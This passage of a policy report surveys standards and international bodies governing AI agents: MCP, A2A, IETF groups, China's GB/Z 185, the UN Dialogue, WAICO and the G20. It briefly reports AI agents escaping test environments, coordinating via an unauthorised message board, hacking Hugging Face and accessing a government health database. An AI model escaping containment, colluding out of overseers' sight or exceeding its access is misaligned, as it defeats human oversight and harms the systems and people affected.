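Bargaining also does little about the false frost report. Every roaster and exporter would agree freely to their deal, but together the deals would still drive up the price. People can infer from the price how much demand there is for coffee, but not whether the frost happened. Bargaining seems best suited to local conflicts in which people know what they want, while a market-wide panic needs a rule that somebody set in advance.

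### Power, surveillance and early mistakes

Whoever ran a common layer for agents could exclude competitors, raise fees or favour its own products. Liu and colleagues see the same risk without a common layer, because they expect a few platforms to end up owning identity, payments and policy if separate systems remain hard to connect. The servers in their own code form a tree, so messages between branches pass through a shared server above them, which could become a bottleneck. They say that only the routing would need to change for the network to work without a centre. Tomašev and colleagues warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that people or agents who captured the central controls could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

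The usual reply is federation, in which several organisations run connected parts of the system, so that if one fails or is taken over, the others keep working. The drawback is that emergency action is slower and less complete. If five networks each served 200 of the thousand roasters' agents and one network ignored the trading halt, its agents alone could spend €80 million and raise the price by 8%.

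Customers could also choose among several arbiters and identity providers within one system. This would limit the power of each, but a dishonest exporter would look for the most lenient arbiter. Common minimum standards would help, although someone would have to set and enforce them.

Surveillance is a danger even if the operator is honest. A complete audit trail would show who buys from whom and at what price. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The roaster's agent could then prove that an order was within its secret spending limit without a trusted intermediary having to check.

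Strong privacy can also protect price-fixers and other criminals. Forethought sees serious drawbacks on both sides and isn't sure how to resolve the conflict. One compromise is to let each provider keep its own records and open them only for a particular dispute. That would be safer than a single database, but it would make collusion across several networks harder to spot.

The third worry is early mistakes. Ruan wants to build institutions now, before agents' habits "calcify", but institutions built in haste can also become hard to change. The official internet standards of the 1980s were designed early and in full, and they turned out badly. Liu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by keeping the core of their protocol small and putting parts that may change, such as payment methods, into replaceable modules. A mistake in the core would still be hard to fix once thousands of companies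 depended on it.

The right to leave gives users some protection from all these problems. Krier relies on it heavily and expects switching between agent providers to become very easy. It may be much harder for an exporter whose 200 successful sales are recorded on one network. The exporter could keep signed credentials for those sales and show them elsewhere, if the new network trusted whoever signed them. But an exporter that chose which credentials to show could also leave out its disputes. To prevent this, the old network would have to pass on unresolved complaints or hold the exporter's deposit until they were settled.

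## Who is writing the standards, and are they converging?

Companies, industry groups, internet engineers and governments are writing standards for AI agents. The American and Chinese designs divide the work in much the same way, and software could probably translate between them for tool use and simple orders. They differ most on identity. China has begun giving agents official codes and plans to make the standard behind them compulsory, while the United States relies on voluntary guidance.

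### From specification to standard

A specification describes how a system should behave, and anyone can write one. It becomes a standard when many parties agree to follow it, usually through a body with rules for handling objections and changes. The IETF relies on rough consensus among engineers, while ISO has national standards bodies vote on a series of drafts, which typically takes about three years. By contrast, Anthropic published MCP with working code, and competitors built it into their products before Anthropic handed it to a foundation.

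| Kind | Example | Who decides | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's open-source project | MCP before December 2025 | The company | Nothing outside the company's own products |
| Industry consortium | Agentic AI Foundation | Member companies and the engineers who maintain each project | Only what members accept by contract, such as rules for using a logo |
| Voluntary international standard | An IETF protocol or an ISO standard | Engineers at the IETF, national bodies at ISO | Nothing on its own |
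| National standard | China's agent standards | A government body | Nothing if it is guidance, but a compulsory one can close a market |

A voluntary standard can become hard to refuse, because a large customer can demand it in a contract and a law can refer to it. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base compulsory technical rules for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. It isn't clear that an AI agent counts as a good, but a country that had its own design adopted as an ISO standard would still find it easier to defend a compulsory version against complaints from trading partners.

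### American guidance and an industry foundation

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the American programme in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three kinds of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on agents' identity and security. The National Science Foundation funds some of the work on protocol security. NIST's guidance on identity is the most concrete result so far. NIST can't make private companies follow it, though federal agencies often write NIST guidance into their contracts.

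The protocols come from industry. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) exists to stop the field from splitting into vendors' incompatible systems. It started with MCP; goose, an open-source agent; and AGENTS.md, a format for a project's instructions to coding agents. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it joined the AAIF in August 2026, as the AAIF announced in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*.

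Some consolidation has already happened. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, in which agents register with a server so that others can find them. IBM's team merged it into A2A in August 2025. But the two remaining protocols, A2A and Model Context Protocol (MCP), could start to overlap. MCP's *Agents Charter* notes that developers already connect whole agents through MCP as if they were ordinary tools, with no common way to discover or delegate to them. A working group is now deciding which of these gaps MCP should fill. If MCP adds much support for delegation, developers will have two ways to do the same job, though both will belong to one foundation.

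### Europe, ISO and the ITU

European standards bodies are mostly working on a different problem, which is how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, turns them into detailed standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a company that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. A company that chooses another method has to prove for itself that it meets them.

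These standards are late, which was a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. They also won't cover how a German agent would send an order to a Kenyan one. *AI, web, and standards* (de Vries, 2026) lists JTC 21 alongside a committee on securing AI at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. But the groups on its list that deal with communication between agents are at the IETF and the W3C, which maintains many of the web's standards.

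ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lets an auditor certify how a company manages AI. An exporter could therefore learn that a roaster has a process for reviewing its agents, but not whether the two companies' agents use compatible messages. The ITU can publish recommendations on networks and identity, but they aren't binding until a country writes them into its law.

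### The internet engineers

In October 2026 the IETF approved a working group called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN). Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), tasks the group with specifying how software looks up an agent's type, address and protocol, possibly through the domain name system. The charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking the results, managing agents' identities and judging whom to trust. DAWN could therefore help the roaster look up the agents of an exporter it already knows, but not find exporters it doesn't know.

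The group already has plenty of proposals to consider. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article, describes about half a dozen ways to record agents in the domain name system. One comes from Verisign, which runs the .com registry, and another from Identity Digital, which says it operates more than 34 million domains. Some are complementary, since one might help software find an agent and another might show who is responsible for it. Southern's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* (2026) reports that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published a separate draft for finding and verifying tools.

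Agreement on how agents communicate is further off. At an IETF meeting in Vienna in July, engineers from Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile, Cisco and Alibaba argued for a new working group. They wanted a common layer beneath MCP and A2A that would track a single task across several agents and across text, sound and video. Their example was a traveller who tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight after other agents have started booking both.

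The chairs asked for a show of hands, which doesn't bind the IETF. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records these results:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
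| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

The last two rows matter most. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to build anything, uncomfortably like what happened with OSI, the official internet standard that lost to working software. One participant asked why the people behind MCP and A2A would rebuild those protocols on a new IETF layer when they already track context and tasks. Another wanted outsiders to prove that the idea could work safely before the IETF looked for gaps to fill.

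W3C also has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. Community groups can publish reports, but only a formal working group can produce a W3C standard. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. That is fair for projects such as Web Bot Auth, but less so for this community group. The scope in W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* includes agent discovery, identity, messages and descriptions, all of which other groups are also working on.

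### China's seven standards

On 26 June 2026 China released seven national standards on agent interconnection, together called GB/Z 185-2026. More than 70 companies helped write them, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). The standards cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description, discovery, interaction and tool use. The ministry says that there is no consensus on MCP and A2A, and that these protocols don't fully meet the industry's needs.

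The design centres on identity. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, gives it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Before two agents do anything together, each must authenticate the other.

*AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state television report that the system is meant to cover all AI agents. Joining is voluntary for now, since the letter Z marks a Chinese standard as guidance. However, the Chinese standards agency plans to make the identity code standard mandatory after pilot users have tested it, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. SESEC warns that agents operating in China may soon need a code to comply. China is also preparing standards for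 auditing agents and for trade between them, but hasn't made clear whether those will be compulsory. A Chinese policy on agents supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public safety, according to an unofficial translation on Coinlive.

Wang and Xia (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, reported for state television that registration providers had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in important industries by late July. This does not show that these agents have worked together. China has also published an English translation of the standards, plans Russian and Arabic versions, and wants to promote the system with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and other regions.

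SESEC thinks China will very probably take its protocols to ISO, the IEC and the ITU once they have matured at home. A closely related design reached the IETF before the national standards came out. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, submitted in January. It divides the system into five areas (users, agents, identity, connection services and tools), and GB/Z 185 has almost the same five. The draft was an individual submission, like Cui's draft on gateways.

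### Two offers of openness

China proposed international cooperation on the same subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The proposal, Cyberspace Administration of China's *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), has ten points. The most technical one supports open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards, written with broad participation by countries. It also seeks mutual recognition at four levels: interfaces, connection protocols, meaning and business processes. The coffee traders' agents disagreed at the level of meaning, about the size of a bag.

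In its other points, the administration calls for joint research on identity, shared infrastructure, safety rules for an agent's whole life cycle, and a framework for moving data across borders that allows for differences between national laws. It wants agents to help with climate change, public health, education and poverty. Developing countries would get open-source tools, training and money, and people with few digital skills would get help to use AI. It also says countries should respect each other's ways of governing and avoid imposing a single model.

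A government could endorse every point in the text without changing any software. The text contains no duties, deadlines or budget, and it doesn't specify who would decide whether two standards were compatible. It also doesn't mention GB/Z 185, MCP or A2A.

American officials had made a different case five months earlier, on a panel with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI at the AI Impact Summit in India. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the discussion. White House adviser Sihao Huang argued that the internet spread because its protocols were open, while closed networks tied to particular countries never reached the same scale. He said this openness benefited everyone and made Silicon Valley very rich. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that before MCP, a customer who wanted to change models had to rebuild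 every connection.

The acting head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation offered brake lights as a model, saying they are red because industry agreed on a colour with NIST's help, not because the government required it. American law has required red brake lights since the late 1960s. The example is still useful, mostly because it shows how a voluntary standard can become a legal requirement.

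Both governments want open standards that let agents from different makers work together, and both want the world to use their own country's technology. NIST's page describes the aim as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and Wang and Xia call the Chinese standards a "Chinese solution" for global governance. They disagree mainly about who should lead. The American approach leaves the choice to companies and their customers, which is quicker but gives most influence to the firms that already have the most users. The Chinese proposal gives governments a larger role and offers poorer countries more help, but it lets every country keep its own rules. A Kenyan official might welcome the promised training but still prefer the protocol that Kenyan exporters' customers already use.

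### Comparing the designs function by function

Suppose that the Kenyan exporter's agent uses A2A and a coffee importer in Shanghai has an agent that follows GB/Z 185. A gateway between them would have to translate five functions:

| Function | GB/Z 185 | MCP and A2A | Could a gateway translate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A registration provider checks the agent and issues a unique code | Each company chooses its own login system and issuers; A2A cards can carry a signature | It can carry both identities, but can't make one issuer acceptable to the other side |
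| Description | A registered account of what the agent can do | An A2A agent card, which the company publishes itself | Mostly, though "green coffee export" may not match a category on the other side |
| Discovery | A service matches requests with registered descriptions | A2A puts the card at a fixed address and has no standard directory | Yes, if the Chinese service accepts a foreign agent's entry |
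| Messages | One to one, in groups, or both | In A2A, one client and one agent for each task | One-to-one messages, yes; group messages need extra work |
| Tool use | A common process and data format for calling tools | MCP | Probably the easiest |

For a simple order, the gateway could read the exporter's card, rewrite it as a Chinese description and turn the importer's order into an A2A message. It would then pass the task's status back to Shanghai. Chinese engineers are familiar with gateways too. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that gateways register and authenticate agents and manage descriptions of their abilities.

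Group work is harder to translate. In the draft by Liu and colleagues, each complete task should have one "leader" that assigns work to "partners", and a shared message queue can send one message to many of them. In A2A, the exporter's agent can hand the freight booking to a shipping agent as a new task that the importer never sees. The gateway would have to present the exporter and the shipping agent as a single partner, or show the importer more of the exporter's business than A2A normally would. If the importer cancelled the order, the gateway would also have to make sure the exporter's agent cancelled the freight booking.

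Rewriting a signed sales confirmation would also invalidate the signature, so the gateway should send the signed original along with the translation. The importer's software can then check the exporter's signature on the original and compare it with the translation.

But translation cannot make the importer trust the Kenyan issuer that vouches for the key. And if Chinese law required a code from an approved registration provider, the importer could not accept the Kenyan credential instead, even if it trusted the issuer. The exporter might have to register in China or trade through a Chinese company that already had a code, unless China recognised the Kenyan issuer.

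The Beijing draft has an optional component that keeps a list of trusted outside domains. Software can read such a list quickly, but an official or a company has to decide who goes on it and what happens when an issuer makes a mistake. The problem is just as real in the other direction, because the exporter could not tell from a unique Chinese code how carefully the registration provider had checked the importer, or whether the provider would help after a fraud.

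A2A leaves this gap partly because of where people expected to use it. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) describes A2A's main use as work among agents inside an organisation's trust boundary, where one administrator can decide which logins to accept. China's standards address the gap by creating official issuers, which could work well within China but makes the question of foreign issuers harder to avoid.

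### Evidence of convergence

Shared drafts are one sign that engineers are trying to solve the same problem together. Employees of China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud and Cisco wrote *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao, Liu and Krishnan, 2026), an IETF draft on how agent protocols could fit together. It shows that Chinese and American companies can still write technical documents together. But this too was an individual submission, and the vote in Vienna shows that the wider group was far from agreeing on what to build.

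Common membership is stronger evidence of convergence when it changes what people do. MCP and A2A now share a foundation, and someone from MCP proposed a change to the charter debated in Vienna. Chinese companies also use the American protocols. Huawei's phones use A2A, and an Alibaba engineer told the Vienna meeting that the company was deploying MCP. This gives such companies a reason to want GB/Z 185 to work with both protocols, since otherwise they would have to maintain two systems.

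MCP and A2A are well ahead in working software. According to Turing Post, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their agent platforms. There is much less published evidence for the Chinese design. It includes the 2,000 codes and a small demonstration. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the Beijing university's protocols with a group of agents that booked a restaurant. Chinese companies may have larger projects they have not described publicly.

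Conformity tests are the weakest point. MCP and A2A both have public tests that developers can run to check whether their software follows the specification. Each test covers only one protocol, so passing it doesn't show that an A2A agent can work with one that uses a Chinese protocol. There seems to be no public test that covers both.

A useful test would connect an A2A seller and a GB/Z 185 buyer from unrelated developers through a gateway. It would include a successful order, an order the seller rejects, a cancellation halfway through and a credential its issuer has just revoked. Each side would have to report the same quantity, price and final status. Today's software could probably pass the first three cases with some work. The revoked credential would be harder because the two sides would need to agree whose revocations counted before the test could begin.

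## Which international bodies exist or are proposed, and what can they do?

Many international bodies discuss AI and a few help test it, but none can routinely order a company abroad to change or stop an agent. The UN, the G7, the OECD and a new organisation in Shanghai work mainly by persuasion. Persuasion may be enough to reach agreement on what the evidence shows, but it would not help much if thousands of agents went wrong in several countries at once.

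### Six jobs for an international body

| Function | Example in the coffee trade | Body with a similar job in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific agreement | Estimating how often agents on the same model fail together | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Setting norms | Deciding what an agent's credential must contain | ITU, for telecommunications |
| Testing systems | Finding out whether hidden instructions fool agents more often in Kiswahili than in English | International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which helps national laboratories compare their results |
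| Checking compliance | Auditing how well Kenya and Germany supervise the companies that issue credentials | ICAO, for aviation |
| Sharing access | Helping a smallholders' cooperative to get and use a good agent | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries |
| Responding to emergencies | Warning every country about a faulty model update | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for nuclear accidents |

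These jobs require different powers. A scientific panel needs credibility but no authority. An auditor needs governments to grant it access, and an emergency body needs to receive information very quickly and perhaps have the right to stop something.

### Four designs from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions and the weaknesses of each. It focuses on powerful general-purpose models rather than agents that trade with each other, but much of its analysis also applies to such agents.

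A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess AI's risks and opportunities, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Ho and colleagues expected politics to interfere and thought there was too little research to assess. A recent IPCC report had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues suspected that a less formal panel might keep up better with the technology.

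An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or outsiders could audit national regulators, as ICAO does. The most intrusive option would be to inspect large data centres. More intrusive checks are harder to agree on. Standards also take a long time to write, states need a reason to join, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may already be outdated and widely available.

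A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. But access alone does little for people who lack the training or infrastructure to use it, and attackers could also use the general-purpose models that help hospitals. Ho and colleagues suggest offering countries access as a reward for accepting safety rules.

The last design, an AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to study safety. But companies might refuse to share their models, and the project could draw scarce safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

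Ho and colleagues don't include emergency response in their list of eight functions, but they suggest that the Collaborative's AI could help repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

### The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. Every country can take part, but the Dialogue can't make binding rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three international lawyers, describes it as a space where countries can compare the approaches of other forums and sometimes make them interoperable.

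One session came quite close to the coffee traders' problem. According to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the Costa Rican co-chair said that agents working across borders would need verifiable identities, traceable delegation, permissions that machines can read, auditable actions and effective revocation. Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", to be advanced before the next Dialogue:

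- shared terms and comparable categories of risk
- consistent documents
- compatible incident reports
- methods for testing AI in several languages.

These would prepare the way for mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates.

A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that the same term can mean different things under different rules. In an ISO standard, he said, "transparency" means that a model's behaviour can be explained, whereas under the EU AI Act a company must also have evidence such as system logs. A product could therefore meet one country's transparency requirement but fail another's. When Infosys tried using AI to match the rules of different countries, it found that it had to compare individual requirements because the headings were misleading.

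The Dialogue's main conclusions contain less of this detail. The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The abstract in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The last includes "inclusive and interoperable approaches", but the abstract doesn't mention agents or any technical standard.

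Countries also disagree about what the Dialogue is for. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI based on human rights law. The article describes access to AI as the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

The scientific panel has moved faster. Its 40 independent experts wrote a first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). One problem it identified was a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous agents, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes. The panel also publishes short briefs. A September brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised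 message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the case.

Two months from incident to brief is very quick for a UN body, and it suggests the panel can be more flexible than Ho and colleagues feared. But the panel can't make a company hand over its records, so its account of the next incident will depend on what the company and the victims choose to share.

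### What the second Dialogue has to produce

The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have a harder task than their predecessors because, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains, they must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members promised to start the Dialogue.

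A common understanding could be too vague to make any difference to the roaster and the exporter, for example if governments agreed only that AI should be safe and inclusive. If they also agreed on what an incident report must contain, a warning written in Nairobi could be useful in Hamburg the same day. The first summary could lead to either kind of agreement, since its co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance.

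Chatham House describes a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives, improve technical interoperability and develop shared safety baselines. This seems more realistic than a new regulator, though somebody would still have to do the detailed work between annual meetings. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at a Geneva event said international forums had succeeded as places for exchange but had not shown how contributions from people outside government affected the results.

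### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Unlike the Dialogue, WAICO is to be a separate intergovernmental organisation with its own members and headquarters. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). More countries signed later that month, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*).

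By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Xinhua reported then that China was still working to get the organisation running and wanted it to focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists international cooperation, trustworthy AI, and wider access to AI technology and services among WAICO's objectives. WAICO therefore most resembles the Collaborative that Ho and colleagues imagined, though nothing published so far suggests that it will develop advanced models.

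The World AI Cooperation Organization may also write norms. When China announced the plan in 2025, a foreign ministry official said the organisation would begin with technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the agreement in much more general terms, as establishing an independent body that promotes cooperation and beneficial, safe and fair AI. The article does not mention agents, technical standards, inspections or penalties.

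Even without binding powers, WAICO could influence how agents connect. For example, if it offered a Kenyan cooperative free software and training that used China's identity codes for agents, the cooperative might adopt that system because it was the one it could afford. Its German customers would then have to handle those codes.

### The testing network, the G7 and the OECD

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the joint tests in nine languages, has the clearest technical job. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. This covers all four countries in the coffee sale (Germany through the EU). China is not a member.

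The network gives governments a way to develop shared methods, but it can't approve an agent, keep one off the market, or demand access to a company's model. Some members have more power at home. For example, the EU can require access to certain models under the AI Act. If German and Kenyan officials both accepted the network's methods, they could more easily recognise each other's test results, but each government would still have to decide whether to do so.

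The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct that asks organisations developing advanced AI to assess and reduce risks and to publish information about how they do so. Companies can report on their practices to the OECD, an organisation made up mostly of richer countries. Outsiders can use these reports to compare what companies say they do, but nobody inspects the companies to check that the reports are accurate.

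The OECD's own AI principles are older and broader. A Japanese government adviser told the Geneva session that Japan had based its national AI law and guidelines on them, so principles can influence law without being legally binding. He also described work with Singapore and other Southeast Asian countries to compare the Hiroshima code with their regional framework. He said they found far more similarities than gaps, and that social or cultural differences could explain many of the gaps. This is encouraging, but his own government supports the project, and broad frameworks are easier to reconcile than the detailed requirements that troubled Infosys.

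In 2026 the G7 concentrated on protecting children. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the G7's commitments included moving from separate national rules towards an interoperable framework among advanced economies. The leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, which would help the coffee traders more directly.

### Britain's proposal for the G20

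Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026 and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it brings together most of the governments with influence over leading AI companies. Singapore isn't a member, and Kenya is represented only through the African Union. G20 declarations aren't legally binding and need every member's agreement, so either the United States or China can block them.

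G20 decisions can still have practical results. The group backed the Legal Entity Identifier, which spread once regulators required it. The Manchester Compact could work the same way if it led to something regulators could adopt, such as a common form for reporting incidents. A promise to keep humans in control would be harder to put into practice, because governments would have to agree on what control means. A roaster who sets a €20,000 budget and lets an agent trade alone might be considered in control in one country but not in another.

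### Bodies that can bind

Treaties have more legal force. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires countries that join to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can also join. But the treaty directly binds only governments, and it leaves each country considerable freedom in how to deal with private firms. It would be more relevant to a government agency that used an agent to decide on benefits than to a disputed coffee order.

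The UN Security Council can bind every UN member when it acts against a threat to international peace. It held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation reports that, on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. France argued that advanced AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it spreads expertise that people could misuse in cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

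The meeting was a briefing and imposed no duties. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a binding decision, and one of them, the United States, opposes global governance of AI. The Council might act after a catastrophe, but it is poorly suited to receiving reports of smaller problems, such as a faulty update to purchasing software.

### Which jobs nobody does

| Function | Who does it now or plans to | What is missing |
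|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | UN scientific panel | Reliable methods for evaluating agents, and a right to see companies' records |
| Norms | OECD, G7, Council of Europe; WAICO and the Manchester Compact may follow | Detailed common rules for agents' identity and authority |
| Testing | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | China, guaranteed access to models, and recognition of the results |
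| Compliance | OECD collects voluntary reports; the Council of Europe's treaty provides for reports by governments | Independent audits |
| Access | WAICO plans to; UN programmes offer training | Proof that the help reaches people who need it |
| Emergencies | A narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents; the Security Council in extreme cases | A service that warns everyone affected, and an agreed way to stop agents in several countries |

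Many international bodies promote norms for AI, but very few deal with compliance or emergencies. This is understandable, since a government gives up little by signing a declaration and much more by letting foreign auditors in.

An auditor could follow ICAO and examine how national authorities supervise the companies that issue credentials or certify agents, rather than test every agent. Those authorities change much more slowly than AI models, so an audit result might remain useful for several years. The exporter would then have some reason to trust a German issuer it had never heard of. Checking whether the roaster's agent could count bags correctly would still require separate tests.

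Emergency warnings for AI could begin with an even simpler arrangement, like the one for nuclear accidents. Five months after the April 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across a border. The IAEA passes the warnings on. An equivalent for AI would need a contact in each country and a rule about which incidents to report, but it would not need the power to shut down AI systems.

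An AI incident would be harder to detect than a nuclear accident, because other countries can measure radiation themselves but can't see that a model update has changed how agents read delivery dates. The system would therefore depend on companies telling their governments promptly.

### Does it matter that the bodies overlap?

In Geneva, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argued against fragmented rules. Under such rules, he argued, companies can move to countries with weaker oversight, and responsibility becomes unclear when a system's developers and users are in different countries. Small firms may not be able to afford to follow several sets of rules, and poorer states may have to copy a larger power's rules or risk losing trade.

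Governments can also exploit the overlap between bodies by taking a proposal to whichever one is most likely to approve it, a practice called forum shopping. A government that wants official codes for every agent might choose an organisation run by states, while one that wants companies to decide might choose an engineers' group or an industry foundation. Both could then claim international support for incompatible designs. Overlap also takes up officials' time, which is a bigger problem for Togo than for the United States.

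Having several bodies also has advantages, because nobody yet knows which approach will work. The internet's protocols were able to overtake the official standards of the 1980s because no single body controlled the whole field. If a dispute between the US and China stops work in one body, engineers and testers can continue in another.

Bodies can also reduce the burden of overlap by comparing their rules, as Japan and its neighbours have done. With a detailed common list of requirements, like the one Infosys recommended, they would not have to compare every pair of frameworks, but writing the list would be a large job.

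Overlap between international bodies is probably useful in research and testing. If two scientific panels examine the same incident separately and reach the same conclusion, their finding is more convincing. Overlap is much more dangerous in incident reporting. Suppose ten exporters notice the same faulty update, and five report it to one register and five to another. If the registers don't share their data, the people running each one may treat five odd orders as a coincidence. Because no worldwide register exists yet, governments can still agree on one, or at least require several registers to exchange reports automatically.

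### Every country, or a capable few?

A few countries produce most advanced AI. The Costa Rican co-chair told the Geneva session that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. She argued that countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages get tested. Meanwhile, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

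A small group might never test an agent in Kiswahili, or might design a credential that a Kenyan cooperative can't get, which is a strong argument for universal membership. Camelli and de Mooij argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the UN must lead. But de Mooij also observes, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy makes real agreement harder, and that countries struggle to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept.

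Ho and colleagues think that small groups of leading or like-minded states may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that such groups can find it harder to bring in other countries later. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has about 40 members but has still got many other states to follow its standards. Ho and colleagues attribute this to self-interest. That self-interest comes partly from pressure, because the task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls and banks are more cautious about business from those countries.

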